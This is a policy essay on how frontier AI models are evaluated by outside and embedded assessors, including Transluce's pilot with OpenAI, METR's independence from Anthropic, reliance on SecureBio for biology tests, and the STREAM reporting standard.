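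Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce staff will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can't publish any results about such models, and OpenAI can ask it to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. The full report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people outside management will see the material withheld from the public. Transluce receives no payment, but OpenAI provides computing power and approves the staff who take part.

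Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to give embedded evaluators the same level of access as employees. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but argues that the programme falls short of this promise. Transluce agrees that it does not have this level of access, describing its own as "not comparable" to an employee's. Goodfire has a different role, which Mowshowitz compares to contract work for OpenAI. Goodfire's work may still come close to the deepest level on Charnock and colleagues' scale, which nobody appeared to have tried on a closed model as of January.

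There is a good case for putting evaluators inside companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing only the finished model could not have caught the July break-in at Hugging Face, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. But Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that these arrangements "may not amount to much" unless the evaluators have enough staff and access and the company takes their findings seriously.

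They also do little about missing domain data. OpenAI's first assessments cover alignment and safeguards, so the assessors will study training records, monitoring systems and models' reasoning. They will learn a lot about whether a model might deceive its developer, but they won't learn whether its advice would work in a laboratory or a power station. Anthropic's work with SecureBio is more promising on this point, because SecureBio brings its own biological tests.

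### Depending on goodwill

Most of this access depends on developers' consent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to act as a check, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where such relationships would often disqualify an auditor.

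The objection about authority is hard to answer. Anthropic compares METR's staff to examiners who work inside banks, but bank examiners have legal authority. But the claim that METR can't be a meaningful check goes too far. METR told the public that Anthropic had redacted most of its best evidence. This embarrassed Anthropic, and the public would not otherwise have known.

Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that government institutes could negotiate model access for outside evaluators, who would then depend less on contracts with developers. Institutes could also take on some of the evaluators' legal liability for a few years while the field is young. CAISI already has agreements with five developers, so it has some relevant experience. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including with funding.

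Even with guaranteed access, each field would have few evaluators. In biology, OpenAI, Anthropic, CAISI and the EU's AI Office all work with SecureBio. This reflects the quality of its work, but it also means that one mistake could affect several organisations' conclusions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three organisations each build their own test, and that each test has an independent 10% chance of containing a serious hidden mistake. The chance that all three tests are flawed is:

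0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

If all three use the same test, the chance is 10%.

Other groups would often struggle to find such a mistake by repeating the test. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, points out that reproducing a test may require the model's weights, which developers of closed models don't release. The software around the model also affects the score, since a weaker model with better software can outperform a stronger one. An outsider who gets a different score may therefore be unable to tell whether the original result was wrong.

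### Other countries and open models

Evaluators outside the United States and Britain find it harder to get early access to the leading closed models, because most of the developers are American. Singapore's institute ran private prompts in Google's enclave pilot, but on an older and smaller model. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that institutes in countries with frontier developers could run the most critical tests for institutes elsewhere. This would save effort, but the other countries would have to trust results they couldn't check. Those countries might also have different priorities, such as testing models' abilities in local languages or attacks on equipment common in their power grids.

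Developers outside the two countries have sometimes disclosed very little, as Ho and Berg found with the French company Mistral and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek. CAISI and AISI have since tested some Chinese models, including Kimi K3, so some evidence can be available even when a developer publishes no results of its own.

Once a developer has released an open-weight model, outsiders can run as many tests as they can afford, and nobody can stop them from publishing the results. But the developer can't withdraw the model if a test finds something dangerous, so testing is most useful before release, when outsiders still need permission.

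Open models also need more demanding tests. An attacker can retrain one to remove its safeguards or improve a particular skill, so Thurnherr and colleagues want evaluators to be able to do the same. They would sometimes test closed models this way too, in case the weights leak. For biology, this means retraining the model on relevant data. An evaluator without good laboratory data could underestimate what an attacker with better data could achieve.

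### Does concentration keep dangerous data safe?

One clear advantage of keeping tests in few hands is that fewer organisations can leak them. Attackers do target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers saw no sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near misses and spent more on security afterwards. A small university group might lack the money or staff to respond as effectively.

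This is a strong argument against giving many people the questions and answers, but most readers of test results don't need them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, developed with advice from 23 experts. Developers would report which threat a test concerns, how many questions it has, who wrote and checked the scoring rules, which version of the model they tested, and how people performed on the test. Where possible, they would also state in advance what result would change their conclusion.

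Almost none of this would help an attacker, but it would let outsiders find many ordinary mistakes, such as the impossible threshold that Ho and Berg noticed in Anthropic's trial. However, the first version of STREAM covers question sets rather than trials with people. The standard also asks developers to report disagreements about what the results mean and how much time they had to interpret the results before release.

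If a detail is too dangerous to publish, STREAM recommends showing it to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and including that party's statement in the public report. More people could then scrutinise the test, but only the third party would be given the hazardous questions.

STREAM covers only how well developers report a test, and a developer could report a poor test perfectly. McCaslin and colleagues accept that even a detailed report may not let others repeat the result, because the model or the questions may remain private. The third party also needs enough expertise to recognise a bad question about a dangerous pathogen, so a developer would often have to ask one of the few organisations that already build these tests.
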